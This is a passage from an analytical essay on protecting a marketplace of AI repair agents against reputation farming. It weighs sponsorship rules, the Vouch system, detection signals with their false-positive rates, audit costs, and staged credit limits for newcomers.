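Someone who knows a newcomer may tell it from a farmer better than any formula can. Suppose a repairer with a $750 limit lends $20 of it to each newcomer it sponsors, and covers their thefts. It can sponsor at most 37 newcomers, so the farmer would need 28 sponsors for the quick theft. A farmer that owns a sponsor has to repay only what the marketplace can prove was stolen. If half the thefts were proved, the farmer would keep about $185 from 37 newcomers. The marketplace should therefore also cut the sponsor's own limit after a proven theft, so that the sponsor risks losing standing worth $1,500.

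Honest newcomers with good connections get in quickly, and the rest need another route. Sponsors may also sell their support, or threaten to withdraw it unless a newcomer hands over part of its earnings. Making sponsors share the loss can also be unfair to them. Collin was in effect Jia Tan's sponsor, and such a rule would have punished him, an unpaid volunteer, for being deceived.

In Vouch, which the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, people can't contribute to a project until someone vouches for them, and a project can block bad contributors by denouncing them (Willison, 2026). The basic design doesn't penalise a sponsor who vouches for a bad contributor. Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, calls the system experimental and leaves each project to decide who may vouch and what the consequences are.

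Projects can also accept one another's lists. That spares honest contributors from proving themselves repeatedly, but it lets a farmer enter through whichever project is least careful. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, describes an index that goes further. It adds up vouches from many projects, gives more weight to popular projects, and may in future approve contributors automatically. A maintainer's judgement about one person would then become part of a score, and a farmer could work out which vouches would raise it with the least effort.

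### Signs of farming and false alarms

Farming can leave traces in the data, but most of them have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Many agents register together or get their first funds from one wallet | A platform registers agents for its customers |
| An agent's clients never hire anyone else | They are small firms that need only one repairer |
| An agent's earnings find their way back to its clients | The two companies buy from each other |
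| Reports arrive at regular intervals in similar words | The clients' agents run the same model |
| The agent seeks much larger jobs as soon as it qualifies | So does any ambitious business |
| New accounts appear only to demand more access for the agent | Satisfied clients have opened accounts to support it |

Registrations on ERC-8004 show that a single sign of farming can mislead. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions, each registering several agents, had created 15,607 agents, or 48% of the total. Platforms that register agents for other people partly explain such concentrations. On BSC, only 22 agents had been registered this way and ownership was spread much more evenly, yet the researchers flagged more than half of the reviewers there. A check for group registrations alone would have flagged many agents on Ethereum and almost none on BSC.

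Even a good alarm will mostly flag honest newcomers if farmers are rare. Suppose 1,000 principals enter the repair market in a year and 20 of them are farmers. An alarm that catches 90% of farmers and wrongly flags 5% of honest principals will flag 18 farmers and 49 honest newcomers, so only 27% of those flagged are farmers. If 300 of the 1,000 were farmers, that share would be 89%. These rates are invented, and a marketplace has to measure its own by auditing a random sample of newcomers, including ones that raised no alarm.

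Requiring two signs would help if they were independent. With the same error rates for each, about 16 farmers and two or three honest newcomers would show both, so 87% of those showing both would be farmers. But a platform that registers many agents together probably also funds them from one wallet, so seeing both of those signs is little more evidence of farming than seeing one.

An alarm should therefore lead to an audit, not a ban. At $50 each, 67 audits would cost $3,350, or about $186 for each farmer caught. The marketplace can hold a flagged newcomer at its present limit until the audit is finished, and should set a deadline so that an honest firm doesn't lose a month's work to a false alarm. Patient farmers will often escape because their clients and work are real. If half of the 20 farmers leave no trace, the alarm catches nine, and only 16% of the newcomers it flags are farmers.

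### Two newcomers under one set of rules

Suppose the repair market combines these defences. The honest newcomer enters with 49 other honest principals. The farmer knows its own agents will share one limit, so it pays nine people $50 each to pose as principals. An agent can still steal half of what clients entrust to it, and the marketplace still proves half of all betrayals.

| Rule | Honest newcomer | Farmer |
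|---|---|---|
| **Registration:** an identity check, one limit per principal and a $25 deposit | Ties up $25, at a cost of about 21 cents a month | Spends $450 on stand-ins and ties up $250 |
| **First jobs:** a $20 limit, a $2,000 budget for all newcomers and one chance per principal in the draw | Gets about eight reserved jobs and finds other small jobs itself | Gets about 83 reserved jobs. Stealing at once would bring in $100 and forfeit $125 on average |
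| **Checks:** random checkers and surprise audits, with an audit after any alarm | Has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a short wait if it happens | Can rarely match its own clients with its own agents, so it does real repairs |
| **Credit:** at most two jobs a day, less for repeated clients, and full weight for failures | Earns nearly full credit by working for many clients | Earns the same credit under all ten names |
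| **After 50 jobs:** a $300 limit | Has earned $300 | Has earned $3,000. A theft would bring in $150 per principal and cost at least $162.50 on average |
| **After six months:** a $2,850 limit | Earns as much as an equally good veteran | Could steal $1,425 per principal, at an average cost of about $2,860 |

At every stage, a farmer who wants money earns more by continuing to repair software than by betraying clients. One who wants to do damage, or who is about to leave the market, may not care about the lost income. If all ten principals betrayed their clients on the same day after six months, they could steal $14,250. The marketplace can reduce that figure only by discovering that the ten are linked, so it should keep looking for shared funds and shared clients long after the principals stop being newcomers.
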